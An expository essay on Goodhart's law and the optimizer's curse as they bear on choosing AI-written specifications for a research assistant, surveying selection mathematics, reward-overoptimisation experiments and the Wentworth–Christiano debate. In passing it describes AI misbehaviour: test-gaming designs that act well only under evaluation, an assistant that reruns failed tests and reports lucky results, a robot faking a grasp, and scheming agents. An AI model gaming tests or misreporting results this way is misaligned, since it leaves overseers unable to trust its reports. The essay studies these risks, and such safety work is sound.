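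The analyst's choice does no harm in this case, because the other two options are also worth zero. If the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. At two standard deviations the figures are 92% and 0.21, and at three they are 98% and 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* the original paper, issued after a consultant spotted an error. The original paper listed the three disappointments as 0.22, 0.05 and zero, so the curse fades much more slowly than first reported.

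The curse is strongest when the options are nearly equal. A panel is probably in that position once it has thrown out the obviously bad drafts and must choose among a few dozen good ones from the same oracle.

### How much of a high score is error

Write the panel's score as S = Q + E, where Q is the design's true quality and E is the reviewers' error. Hidden flaws enter through E. If the panel would have deducted two points for a flaw but never noticed it, the flaw adds two points to the error. Set the average quality and the average error at zero, so that a typical draft scores zero and is worth zero. Suppose also that both are normally distributed and that the error does not depend on the quality. A design with score s then has an expected quality of

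s × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E)),

where var means the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Call the fraction k. To see why the formula holds, subtract k times the score from the quality and look at the remainder, Q − kS. The covariance of quality with score is var(Q), because the error has nothing to do with the quality. The variance of the score is var(Q) + var(E). The covariance of the remainder with the score is therefore var(Q) − k × (var(Q) + var(E)), which is zero. For sums of normal variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score is. That leaves an expected quality of ks.

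The formula also holds for the winner of a best-of-N choice, because the panel picks the winner by its score alone and the score carries no information about the remainder. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) prove the best-of-N version in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*.

Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and variance one. Then k, the ratio of a draft's expected quality to its score, is one half, and the standard deviation of the scores is √2. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-rated of 1,000 drafts scores about 4.6 on average, while its expected quality is about 2.3.

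| Drafts | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Quality of the best draft in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

As the number of drafts grows, the panel overrates its winner by more, but the winner's quality also keeps rising. At 1,000 drafts, the winner is worse than an average draft only about one time in a thousand. As long as k is above zero, the design with the highest score is the best choice the panel can make. So if the optimizer's curse were the only problem, the laboratory would be too optimistic about its new research assistant, but it would have picked the right one. It could correct its expectations by multiplying the score by k.

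When the panel is less accurate, the winning draft scores higher but is worth less. If the standard deviation of the panel's error doubles, the winner of 1,000 drafts scores about 7.2 and is worth about 1.4. A laboratory that judged its panels by their winners' scores would therefore prefer the worse panel.

An imperfect panel also has to read more drafts to do as well as a perfect one. With equal variances, it needs about 40 to match a perfect panel that reads ten. Reddy M and Karmakar's simple formula gives ten squared, or 100, but their simulations showed that it greatly overestimates the number needed when there are few drafts.

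An error in the score can lead to a bad selection only if it differs from one design to another. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount. It ranks the designs in the same order as their true quality, so selecting by it does no harm, however extensive the search.

### When a harder search picks worse designs

Normally distributed errors are fairly harmless because very large ones hardly ever occur. Extreme values are much more common in distributions with heavier tails.

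Suppose a design's true quality lies between 0 and 1, the error is typically about 1, and some design scores 20. The design could be perfect with an error of 19, worthless with an error of 20, or somewhere in between. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of one, an error of 19 is about 300 million times as likely as an error of 20, so the design is almost certainly close to perfect. If the errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one, an error of 19 is only about 2.7 times as likely. The ratio would be the same at a score of 200, because beyond a certain point a higher score gives no further evidence of quality. If the errors follow a power law, in which the chance of an error falls off as some power of its size, the ratio gets closer to one as the score rises. With an exponent of 3.5, it is already down to 1.2 at a score of 20. An extreme score is then almost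 no evidence of quality, and on average the winner is little better than a draft picked at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, measure the correlation between score and quality among only the top-scoring options as selection becomes stricter. With normal errors, the correlation shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. With exponential errors and bounded quality, it reaches zero and stays there, so further selection is useless but harmless. They call this a weak Goodhart's law. With power-law errors and bounded quality, the correlation becomes negative. Quality rises at first, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been with no selection. They call this a strong Goodhart's law.

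El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rough rule for how strict a selection can safely be if errors have heavy tails. With a correlation of 0.9 between score and quality, it can be counterproductive to be more selective than the top 49%. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. To pick the top 1% safely, the correlation has to be about 0.99995, and no human panel comes close to that. But the rule depends on quality being bounded. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang let quality follow a power law too, with a thinner tail than the error, selection in their example became harmful only at about the top one in four million. When quality had the heavier tail, the highest scores were an excellent guide to quality. The danger of strict selection therefore depends on whether huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality. For a research assistant's specification they may well be, because an assistant can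 do only so well at a given job, whereas a reviewer who misunderstands a specification can misjudge it by any amount.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, derive the matching results for best-of-N. As N grows, the winner's expected quality approaches the maximum with normal errors, levels off with exponential-type errors, and returns to the average with heavy-tailed ones. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, quality always declined with the heaviest-tailed errors they tried. With a milder heavy-tailed distribution, quality was still improving at 512, though the theory says it must eventually decline.

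#### Errors that are larger for bad designs

All of this assumes that reviewers misjudge good and bad designs to the same degree. If they misjudge bad designs more, even normally distributed errors can lead to a bad choice. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on the reference site Arbital about an idea of Yudkowsky's, gives an example. Someone must choose among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The estimates are unbiased, but a bad action will have the highest one about 90% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if the error varies most among low-quality options, picking the top-rated option from a large enough set gives a worse result than picking at random.

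This seems a realistic worry for the panel. Its members have read many conventional specifications and can judge one to within a point or so. They will make much larger errors about strange, complicated specifications, which are probably worse on average. The larger N is, the more likely the winner is to be strange and complicated.

#### A rare flaw that only a wide search finds

The harm can also come from a single rare flaw. Suppose one draft in 10,000 contains a rule that lets the assistant rerun any test it fails and hand in only the last result. Such a draft scores about 10 in review, but its actual quality is −3 because the assistant would report lucky results as findings. For all other drafts, quality and error are normally distributed with equal variances.

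Among 100 drafts, there is a 1% chance that at least one contains the rule, and the winner is worth 1.7 on average. Among 1,000 drafts, the chance is about 10%, and the winner's average value is 1.8. Among 10,000 drafts, the chance is 63%, and the winner's average value is −0.9, which is worse than a draft picked at random. A laboratory that increased N step by step would see steady improvement up to a few hundred drafts and would have little reason to expect the later decline.

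Gui and colleagues show that this lack of warning is a general feature of best-of-N. The winner of N candidates comes almost entirely from the top 1/N or so of the score distribution. At N = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1%. A defect confined to the top one in 10,000 scores therefore has almost no effect until N is in the thousands. This means that no trial on one pool can guarantee the result of a search through a larger one. Such a defect also hardly affects the panel's average accuracy, which is what most evaluations measure.

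### The forms of Goodhart's law

So far the error has come from the review process, and nobody has tried to exploit it. Goodhart's law also covers cases where somebody does. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which selecting on a measure can break its connection with the goal.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) identifies this form with the optimizer's curse. Its example is a basketball team chosen by height alone. Taller people tend to play better, but the chosen players will be worse than their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental form, because no inexact measure can avoid it.

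An **extremal** failure occurs when the measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not at the extremes. The measure may be a simplification that happened to fit the ordinary cases, or its relationship to the goal may change beyond a certain point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Similarly, a panel may have learned from ordinary specifications that clear writing goes with clear thinking, but the ten clearest of 10,000 drafts may be clear because they leave out the difficult cases.

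**Causal Goodhart** happens when someone changes a measure directly, which breaks its link to the quality it was supposed to track. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. Suppose the best past specifications had long sections on record-keeping because careful designers wrote them. If the panel notices the pattern and tells the oracle to put such a section in every draft, the sections will no longer distinguish careful drafts from careless ones.

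**Adversarial.** Another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the agent already had those goals and cases where the person in charge created them with an incentive. The second type is called the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India, where the British supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

The regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law require only selection, so they still apply when the oracle is disinterested. The causal form requires someone to intervene, but the panel can do that itself through its comments. Only the adversarial form requires an agent whose aims differ from the panel's, so an oracle with no stake in the successor might seem to rule it out.

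An oracle with no stake in the successor it designs can still aim for a high score in the review. One reason is the cobra effect. Developers who train an oracle on approval are in effect rewarding it for approval, and it can learn to do whatever raises the score without having any interest in what the laboratory builds.

The adversary may also be in the design itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a search through a large and varied enough space is bound to find some options that use adversarial strategies themselves. A specification for a research assistant describes something that will pursue goals, and some possible assistants would behave well under test because they were being tested. If one of them is among the drafts, the panel will rate it highly, even though the oracle had no such purpose in writing it. This is Armstrong's argument about siren worlds in another setting, and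 it is open to the same doubt, since an oracle that mostly writes ordinary specifications may seldom produce such a draft. Demski and Garrabrant expect the forms of Goodhart's law to appear in roughly this order as the search becomes more powerful: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. They add that the adversarial form is especially hard to detect in a weak search.

### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's Curse. People want an AI to act on their true values, V, but can only give it a proxy for them, U. If the AI searches for whatever scores highest on U, it will tend to choose options where U exceeds V by the most, even if U is right on average. The search therefore tends to find mistakes in the definition of U, and a more powerful search finds smaller and rarer ones. Yudkowsky compares this to a genie who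 has no interest in harming anybody but finds the loophole in a wish because it is looking for very large values of U.

The distinction between random and fixed errors is central for a disinterested oracle. In Smith and Winkler's example, the errors are random noise that a second independent estimate would expose, whereas the errors Yudkowsky describes are fixed features of the measure. If the panel wrongly believes that a detailed monitoring plan makes a specification safer, it will make the same mistake on every reading, and each further draft is another chance to find a specification that benefits from that mistake.

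The same effect occurs even if nobody compares a list of candidates. Arbital's entry notes that gradual adjustment towards higher scores also searches a space of possibilities, and will follow the errors in the same way. The formula for training on approval multiplies the probability of each design by e^(r/β). If β is 1, and one draft in 1,000 has a hidden flaw that raises its score seven points above the others, which all score the same, then training multiplies the odds of the flawed draft by e^7, or about 1,100. The trained oracle will write that draft more than half of the time. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, treats RLHF as this sort of reweighting and also finds that it can amplify the errors in a learned reward.

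But Goodhart's Curse doesn't always strike, and Arbital's entry says that nobody had yet given a convincing account of when it does. The entry credits Garrabrant with observing that in the normal case the highest-scoring option is still the best bet, as in the table above. The results on heavy tails supply part of the missing condition. The entry also describes an asymmetry. An AI that maximised human happiness would produce more smiles than usual, but an AI that maximised smiles might cover everything in microscopic smiling faces, which involve no happiness at all. In the same way, a sound specification will usually get a good score from the panel, but the specification with the best score isn't necessarily sound.

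### What happens in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 paper is the classic measurement of reward model overoptimisation. Its experiments used a fixed "gold" model in place of human judges, trained proxy models on its preferences, and then optimised a system against the proxies. At first, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the system's distance from its starting point. It then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

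Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, later repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to study how much selection a proxy can support. They trained smaller proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of the gold model's preferences and used each proxy to choose among as many as 8,192 answers. The best gold score that any amount of selection could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preferences, which increases by only 40% between 600 preferences and 300,000. Their theory implies that developers should let the amount of selection grow with the logarithm of the data, and that selecting harder than this risks exploiting the proxy. All the preferences came from a model, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human judges for future work.

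#### Choosing among programs

Computer programs make a good test because running a program shows whether it works. Reddy M and Karmakar set 60 tasks, each with a hidden four-step program in a language of six instructions, such as "add one" and "square". A candidate program's true quality was the share of eight test cases it got right. One selector ran the candidates and picked the one that passed the most cases. The other was a simple statistical model, trained on 1,000 labelled programs for each task, that rated a program by its length, which instructions it contained, and which were adjacent.

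With a single candidate, the average quality was 0.08. The selector that ran the programs improved steadily as N grew, reaching 0.83 at N = 2,048. The learned selector did best near N = 512, where it achieved about 31% of what the program-running selector did, then fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, even though its estimate of the winner's quality rose throughout. Its final choices were still slightly better than random, but it had lost nearly everything gained by a lighter search.

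This is a tiny problem with a deliberately crude judge, and the decline did not recur in a larger replication. Reddy M and Karmakar fixed their criteria in advance and used a language with about ten billion possible programs. The crude judge levelled off, at 0.19 with 256 candidates and 0.18 with 4,096. A stronger judge, which had more information about each program, kept improving up to 4,096 candidates but fell further behind the selector that ran the programs. Its winners were 94% as good as that selector's in a light search and 59% as good with 4,096 candidates.

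Results were similar when language models acted as judges. Reddy M and Karmakar had a small Anthropic model write up to 48 solutions per Python exercise, and had two Anthropic models grade them without running the code. On one set of exercises, the weaker judge's choices achieved 84% of a perfect selector's result with two candidates and 73% with 32. The stronger judge went from 86% to 82%, a drop small enough to be chance.

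Reddy M and Karmakar then looked for the solution in each batch of 32 that the weaker judge had overrated the most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's grade for that solution exceeded its true result by 0.53 on average. On 13% of the exercises where the solutions differed in quality, the judge gave 0.8 or higher to a solution that passed no more than a fifth of its tests. No one had asked for misleading code in these batches. When the researchers did ask a model for subtly wrong code, the judge graded it below its true results, mostly because the code turned out to work. That failed attempt is little evidence of what a capable deceiver could do. The honest batches are better evidence, because they show that ordinary variation produces badly overrated solutions. They don't show how often the judge would choose one, since the comparison deliberately picked the most overrated solution.

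Gui and colleagues tested how common such failures are in less artificial conditions, using 13 learned reward models and five sets of tasks with checkable answers, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers with the top eighth of scores were no worse than average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. One model did best when choosing between two programs, and had lost about six percentage points of correctness by the time it chose among 32. Three others did worse than random selection even with two candidates, and had lost between 8 and 17 points by 32. One of these three had 340 billion parameters. Gui and colleagues did not establish why code was the exception. This exception is a problem for the laboratory because a specification for an AI system is more like a program than an answer to a mathematics question.

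#### Robots that plan with learned preferences

The starkest case may come from robotics. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied simulated robots that choose their movements by searching. At each step, the planner takes the movement that an imitation-trained controller would make, generates 256 noisy variations on it, and rates them all with a scorer. It then acts on a weighted average that favours the highest-rated ones, and a single setting, the temperature, determines how strongly. The scorers were trained on preferences between pairs of short recordings. Some preferences came from crowd workers, some from a simulated judge, and some from Bakshi and Bose themselves, who compared clips without knowing which was better.

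In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer, and a controller trained by imitation succeeded in all ten runs. A gentle search starting from that controller, guided by a scorer trained on 300 comparisons made by one author, also succeeded every time. A harder search with the same scorer left the drawer shut in all 20 runs, and the robot's true performance fell 76% below the original controller's. Recordings showed the arm pulling at the air about ten centimetres short of the handle. With a perfect scorer, the harder search outperformed the controller, so the fault lay in the learned scorer.

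That scorer had passed its checks. The author's choices agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs where he or she had a preference, and the scorer predicted held-out choices with 97% accuracy, the highest of any scorer in the study. The failure seems to involve the 55 pairs that looked equally good to the author. When Bakshi and Bose used all 300 pairs, ranked correctly, the hard search opened the drawer in six runs out of ten. When they left out those 55 and ranked the rest correctly, it never did. The planner had to choose among nearly identical movements, but the scorer had learned only from easy comparisons.

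The ordinary accuracy checks failed for the same reason. Another drawer scorer correctly predicted 88% of held-out preferences, but its ratings of the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true value. In Gui and colleagues' study, by contrast, a model's general accuracy at ranking answers predicted trouble almost as well as their specialised measure. This is probably because Gui and colleagues measured accuracy on the same kind of answers that the model had to choose among, while Bakshi and Bose's held-out pairs came from behaviour that the planner soon moved away from.

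More data sometimes helped. With 2,000 simulated preferences instead of 500, a hard search became safe for the drawer task but not for a task where the arm slides a plate. In a separate test of plain best-of-N, a scorer trained on 500 pairs chose worse movements on both tasks than a single noisy attempt once N reached 16. A scorer trained on 2,000 pairs beat the single attempt at every N. On a window-opening task, a harder search helped no matter how little data the scorer had. These are simulations with small scorers, most of the results rest on ten runs, and the human preferences came from only two people.

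The paper attributes its results to both of the main mechanisms. With simulated preferences on the drawer task, the scorer's rating of what the robot did rose as the robot's true performance fell. The paper interprets this as the extremal form, because the search had found situations that the scorer overrates. With human preferences, the rating fell as well. The paper interprets this as the optimizer's curse repeated at every step, with plans that looked good when the planner chose them but disappointed when it carried them out.

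A panel picking the best of 1,024 specifications faces the same kind of choice as the planner, because the panel would find the top drafts in a large batch hardest to tell apart.

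## Whether most convincing designs are sound

The calculations so far have assumed a rate at which the oracle drafts designs with hidden flaws, such as 20% or one in 10,000. An argument from a 2022 online discussion implies a far higher rate. According to this argument, there are so many more ways for a design to look sound than to be sound that almost every design able to convince a panel is flawed.

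The discussion followed Jan Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Leike, who then led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), proposed that researchers build an AI system good enough to help them find better alignment methods, instead of trying to solve the problem once and for all. A laboratory that asks an oracle to specify a research assistant is following a similar plan.

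### The counting argument

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that the plan ignored its main problem, Goodhart's law. He expected that people who pick research that looks promising would also pick research that fools them. He asked readers to imagine every possible ten-page document, and an evaluator who picks out, with any help she likes, those she would consider good alignment proposals. He argued that actually being good is a further, complicated condition, and that in a very large space each such condition shrinks the number of remaining documents by an exponential factor. Proposals that look good and are good must therefore be exponentially rarer than proposals that look good.

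Another commenter put numbers on this. Of the 2^10,000 possible strings of 10,000 bits (about 200 words of plain text), perhaps 2^1,000 are coherent English, 2^200 look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and 2^100 are correct. Picking a promising proposal at random would then yield a correct one about once in 10^30 attempts. To do better, a system needs 100 bits of selection towards truth. More selection for appearance can't supply them, because all 2^200 proposals already look promising. The commenter thought the bits could plausibly come from somewhere else.

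Those 2^200 proposals might not stay convincing if a top researcher spent a week studying each one. The same argument accounts for longer review by assuming that people eventually find the truth, so fewer wrong proposals remain convincing as the reviewer takes more time.

| Review | Proposals that still convince | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| A quick rating during training | 2^300 | 1 in 2^200 |
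| A day's thought by an expert | 2^250 | 1 in 2^150 |
| A month's thought | 2^200 | 1 in 2^100 |
| Five years' thought | 2^150 | 1 in 2^50 |

On these figures, an expert who studied a randomly chosen proposal for five years and still found it convincing would have about one chance in 10^15 of being right. Nobody measured these figures. They illustrate how the conclusion could hold even with much more careful review, but they are not evidence that it does.

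### Applying the count to human researchers

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, answered that the argument applies equally to human authors. A person could write just as many convincing but wrong documents as a model could, so by the same reasoning almost everything that looks like good human work should be bad too. Christiano thought this "kind of true and kind of not true". He also noticed that the argument gives the same answer however clever the evaluator is, and took this as a sign that it was missing what matters. He found it absurd to suppose that evaluating is no easier than generating until the evaluator is nearly perfect. Wentworth agreed that this was a crux of their disagreement.

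Instead of counting documents, Christiano suggested imagining a capable person with no scruples who is paid only for a convincing proposal. If the review is short, bluffing is obviously the easier way to earn the money. If it is long, and critics who know as much as the author can point out flaws, Christiano expected good work to quickly become easier than faking it, though he said this depends on the kind of work.

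Wentworth replied that human authors have an advantage the count leaves out. They can observe how they arrived at a proposal, so they can trust the process as well as the proposal itself. Authors who explain their thinking well can pass some of this trust on to readers, and a whole train of thought is harder for a person to fake than a conclusion. He expected this to work much less well with an AI, whose reasoning is probably unlike ours. An AI might find it easier to write a train of thought that people can follow than to reach its conclusion that way.

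This reply defends the conclusion by giving up part of the argument. If a trustworthy process makes human proposals better than the count predicts, then soundness depends on the process that produces a proposal, and the number of possible proposals isn't enough to determine it.

### Why the way designs are generated matters more than their number

Suppose the oracle drafts 1,000 specifications for the research assistant. The panel finds 40 convincing, and 30 of those are sound. So 75% of the convincing drafts are sound, however many other convincing specifications the oracle could have written. Counting how many of all possible convincing specifications are sound gives the right percentage only if the oracle is equally likely to write each one.

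With the commenter's numbers, a 75% success rate requires an average correct proposal to be about 10^30 times as likely to appear as an average convincing but wrong one. Training can favor some outputs by much more than that. On the same numbers, only one string in 2^9,000 is coherent English, yet language models write coherent English nearly every time because training on human text supplied the 9,000 bits of selection. It is unclear whether anything in training also supplies the roughly 100 bits needed to favor correct proposals over convincing but wrong ones.

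Imitation might supply some of the sound designs. The commenter who proposed the numbers assumed that truth-seeking people doing alignment research reach only a tiny part of the 2^200 persuasive ideas, and that most of what they reach is true. Another participant argued that Wentworth's worry arises only if developers train a model on human evaluations of its research. On this view, a model that only imitates existing research should fool people no more often than that research already does, and could still speed up the field. But such a model is limited by what it copies. People want help from an AI because they don't know how to do the work, so their examples will contain their own mistakes. Joshua Clymer, in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, calls this worry "garbage-in, garbage-out" and attributes it to Yudkowsky and Wentworth.

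If the panel only passes or fails drafts, 75% of the convincing ones are sound whether the laboratory asks for ten or ten thousand. The exact formula for training on approval multiplies each design's old probability by e^(r/β), where r is its score, so two designs with equal scores keep the same relative odds however small β is. Approval shifts the balance towards unsound designs only where they outscore sound ones. With β at 1 and a ten-point scale, the largest possible shift is a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. That could turn 30 sound designs for every 10 unsound ones into about one for every 7,300, but only if every unsound design scored ten and every sound one zero. Both types have to convince the panel, so their scores should be much closer.

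Armstrong argues that siren worlds should be rarer than pleasant ones because concealment takes extra machinery, which suggests that a search might find sound designs more easily. A specification for an assistant that fakes every test must include both the fault and a way to recognise tests, and a good specification may be easier to write. This helps against elaborate deception but not against the rule that drops failed runs from very long logs. That rule needs no concealment when none of the panel's tests produce logs long enough to trigger it.

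### How accurate the reviewers need to be

Leike separated two versions of the claim that evaluating a proposal is easier than writing one. The strong version is that reviewers can tell all the good proposals from the bad, or at least never accept a bad one. If that were true, he thought, training on human feedback would be enough for his plan. He doubted it, and strongly agreed that people would eventually find it very difficult to tell sound AI-written proposals from those that merely look sound. The weaker version is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at writing them. He was fairly optimistic that this level of supervision would be enough.

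Leike also remarked that wrongly accepting a bad proposal matters far more than wrongly rejecting a good one, because a laboratory can make up for rejections by using more computing power. Suppose 1% of the oracle's drafts are sound. A lenient panel approves 90% of the sound drafts and 10% of the flawed ones. It approves about one draft in nine, but only 8% of those it approves are sound. A strict panel approves 5% of the sound drafts and one flawed draft in 10,000. The oracle must write about 1,700 drafts for each approval, but 83% of the approved drafts are sound.

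The strict panel's result depends on a very low false positive rate, and shortcuts raise that rate. If a flaw raises a draft's chance of approval from one in 10,000 to one in 100, it needs to appear in only one of every hundred flawed drafts to double the number of flawed designs that get through. The panel loses little by rejecting a draft, but rejecting more drafts can't make up for a flaw it can't see.

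Reviewers' accuracy also varies with the subject. Christiano observed that in mathematics, physics and computer science people recognise a good answer far more easily than they produce one, and he placed alignment somewhere between these fields and those where everything rests on complicated judgments. Wentworth thought checking is easy where people have found a precise formulation of what they care about and difficult, even in physics, where they haven't. Alignment researchers don't yet have such formulations. Christiano answered that people can also recognise a precise formulation more easily than they can invent one.

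Another participant brought up AES, a widely used encryption standard, and guessed that designing it took about 10% of the effort cryptographers had spent learning to recognise good ciphers by discovering the attacks a cipher must resist. Even so, nobody knew how to prove AES secure. Christiano maintained that recognising a good cipher is easier than creating one, and that mistakes don't change this.

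The two sides seem to be talking about different quantities. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth guessed that Christiano considers verification generally easy in some sense. But checking can be easier than creating and still be hard. A reviewer who could never have designed a cipher, but finds half the weaknesses in the ones she reads, is a better checker than designer, and she would still approve many insecure ciphers. The laboratory needs to know how many of the research assistant's flawed specifications the panel accepts, and it can't learn that by comparing how well the panel checks specifications with how well it could write them.

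### Problems that nobody can see

Reviewers can often learn from their mistakes, just as engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that this process may break down. He expects humanity to survive if alignment can be solved this way, so he thinks researchers should concentrate on the cases where it can't.

Wentworth's first example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers respond by writing software that fails silently. Customers see no improvement, and their experience probably gets worse over time as undetected problems pile up. Wentworth thinks RLHF works the same way and calls it "uniquely terrible", because it is the only alignment strategy he knows of that makes problems harder to see. It fixes some problems in the short term,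 but it selects for whatever human raters systematically overlook, even when the model isn't very capable. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to hold its hand in front of a ball so that the human observer thought it had grasped the ball.

A commenter objected that Wentworth had divided cases too neatly into those where iterative design works and those where it fails. If it can work more or less well, a technique that fixes some problems and hides others may still be enough for developers to survive. Wentworth answered that companies will train away the problems they notice anyway, so alignment researchers add nothing by working on it. That is a reason for researchers to work on something else, but it doesn't show that feedback makes designs worse. Rejecting visible flaws can greatly reduce the share of flawed designs, as in the example where it fell from 60% to 20%. Wentworth's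 claim is strongest where the panel has already removed most of the flaws it can see, and further pressure mainly rewards concealment.

Wentworth also describes flaws that can stay hidden without any selection for approval. Someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage, builds it, finds that it works and shares the plans. The model would have said that the design could easily be turned into a bomb, but nobody asked. A disinterested oracle might likewise answer only the question it gets, in which case the panel's review would cover only the dangers that somebody thought to ask about.

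His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. Its harms took decades of large-scale use to appear, so no ordinary laboratory test would have shown them. A research assistant could cause similar trouble if its bias towards tidy findings changed what a laboratory's researchers believed a little each month.

Advice from an AI may not help a reviewer who lacks the background to judge it. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching a rival make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. One AI tells him that the powder will explode, and another that the procedure is a ceremony that lets people see distant places. Neither claim seems more obviously true to the lord, and he would need far more knowledge to follow a debate between the AIs. He could test the powder, but he would have to follow a procedure he doesn't understand and mix explosives at home. A panel of AI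 researchers is better able to judge an oracle's designs than the lord is to judge the powder, at least while the designs use ideas the researchers know.

### Delegating work that one cannot do

In the comedy sketch *The Expert*, a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some drawn in green ink and some transparent. An expert tries to explain why he can't draw them. Wentworth uses the sketch in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) to argue that the customer's ignorance is the main obstacle to delegating thought. The customer doesn't know what to ask for or what is possible, and can't tell an expert from a confident fool. Training the AI to be a better expert does little to fix this.

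The customer may also not notice that anything has gone wrong, and so can't learn from the failure. Wentworth imagines a user who asks a language model whether a proposed action will turn out well. The model predicts what text would usually follow such a question. Someone inspects the model's internals and sees that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so the boss trusts the answer. The inspection is accurate, but it checks for deception, and the actual problem is that the answer has nothing to do with the facts.

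People often delegate work they can't do themselves. Nobody could design an iPhone or an airliner alone. A manager who can't program can still test whether an app's feature works, and Kennedy could have recognised a Moon landing without understanding rocketry. Experts can compete to do the work as long as the customer can recognise success and offer a reward that the experts believe they will receive.

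Wentworth thinks problems are the default in such cases, though he doesn't claim they are inevitable. When delegation succeeds, he expects that the customer could have done the individual pieces, is buying a fairly standard product, or only needs to keep up appearances. Where none of these holds, experts usually keep each other honest. Patients are easily fooled by placebos, but other doctors have some idea of what should work. His uncle, who runs a septic-tank business, hired someone to write a customer-tracking app and got a slow, buggy mess. Another participant objected that nobody needs to know how to code to see that software is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed and said his uncle had noticed, but couldn't find a competent developer without paying for a whole app each time.

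With both the Moon landing and the slow app, the result shows whether the work was good. The laboratory's panel has to judge the specification before the assistant exists, and some flaws may not show up even afterwards. So most everyday delegation is weak evidence that the panel will succeed. Hiring researchers may be a better comparison, and Rohin Shah, in *rohinmshah's Shortform*, offers it as the right way to think about AI researchers. An employer may hire somebody whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it, a risk that employers manage but don't eliminate. Shah expects this risk to be more severe with AI, but not different enough to change his general approach.

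A later review of Wentworth's essay accepted many of his points but found him uncharitable to the other side. If checking were no easier than creating, the reviewer argued, the exchange of ideas would hardly work, and someone who had solved alignment would be no more persuasive than someone who hadn't. The reviewer could imagine a laboratory getting useful work from AI if it moved one step at a time and thought about each proposal for a long time. A reckless laboratory would presumably ask its AI about safety and follow the advice without examining it carefully.

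Wentworth advises the people delegating the work to learn more about alignment, and he expects even partial knowledge to help. This fits the shortcut calculation, in which any increase in the panel's chance of detecting a shortcut slows its spread, and a large enough increase reverses it.

### Why an agent's mistakes may be harder to see than a person's

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the fullest recent case that approval hides flaws without anyone intending it. They consider a programme in which AI agents help to research the safety of the next generation of agents, which then helps with the one after. Each round ends with an overall assessment of how likely the new system is to be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing an objective of its own. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the current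 agents are not scheming, and argue that the assessment could still be convincing and catastrophically wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues start from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The code for an experiment is mostly easy to check, but it is hard to check a conclusion about what the experiment implies for a much more capable system, because nobody can safely give that system the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how far the results carry over. Bowkis and colleagues add that combining many such results is itself a difficult judgment.

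Human researchers make errors on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why reviewers may find an agent's errors harder to spot.

- Training on human feedback makes an agent's work look right to human judges. The errors that remain resemble those that judges miss, and may become harder to spot as training continues.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file whose name gives the purpose away to the system it is testing. Few reviewers would think to check for that, though it is easy to fix once somebody notices.
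- Agents that share parameters, training data and training methods will tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people.
- Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and reviewers under pressure to keep up will catch less.
- Some solutions may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

Only the first reason is a direct effect of selecting for approval. An agent not trained on human feedback could still make alien mistakes or write more than people can read. A laboratory could therefore remove approval from a disinterested oracle's training and still face most of the listed problems.

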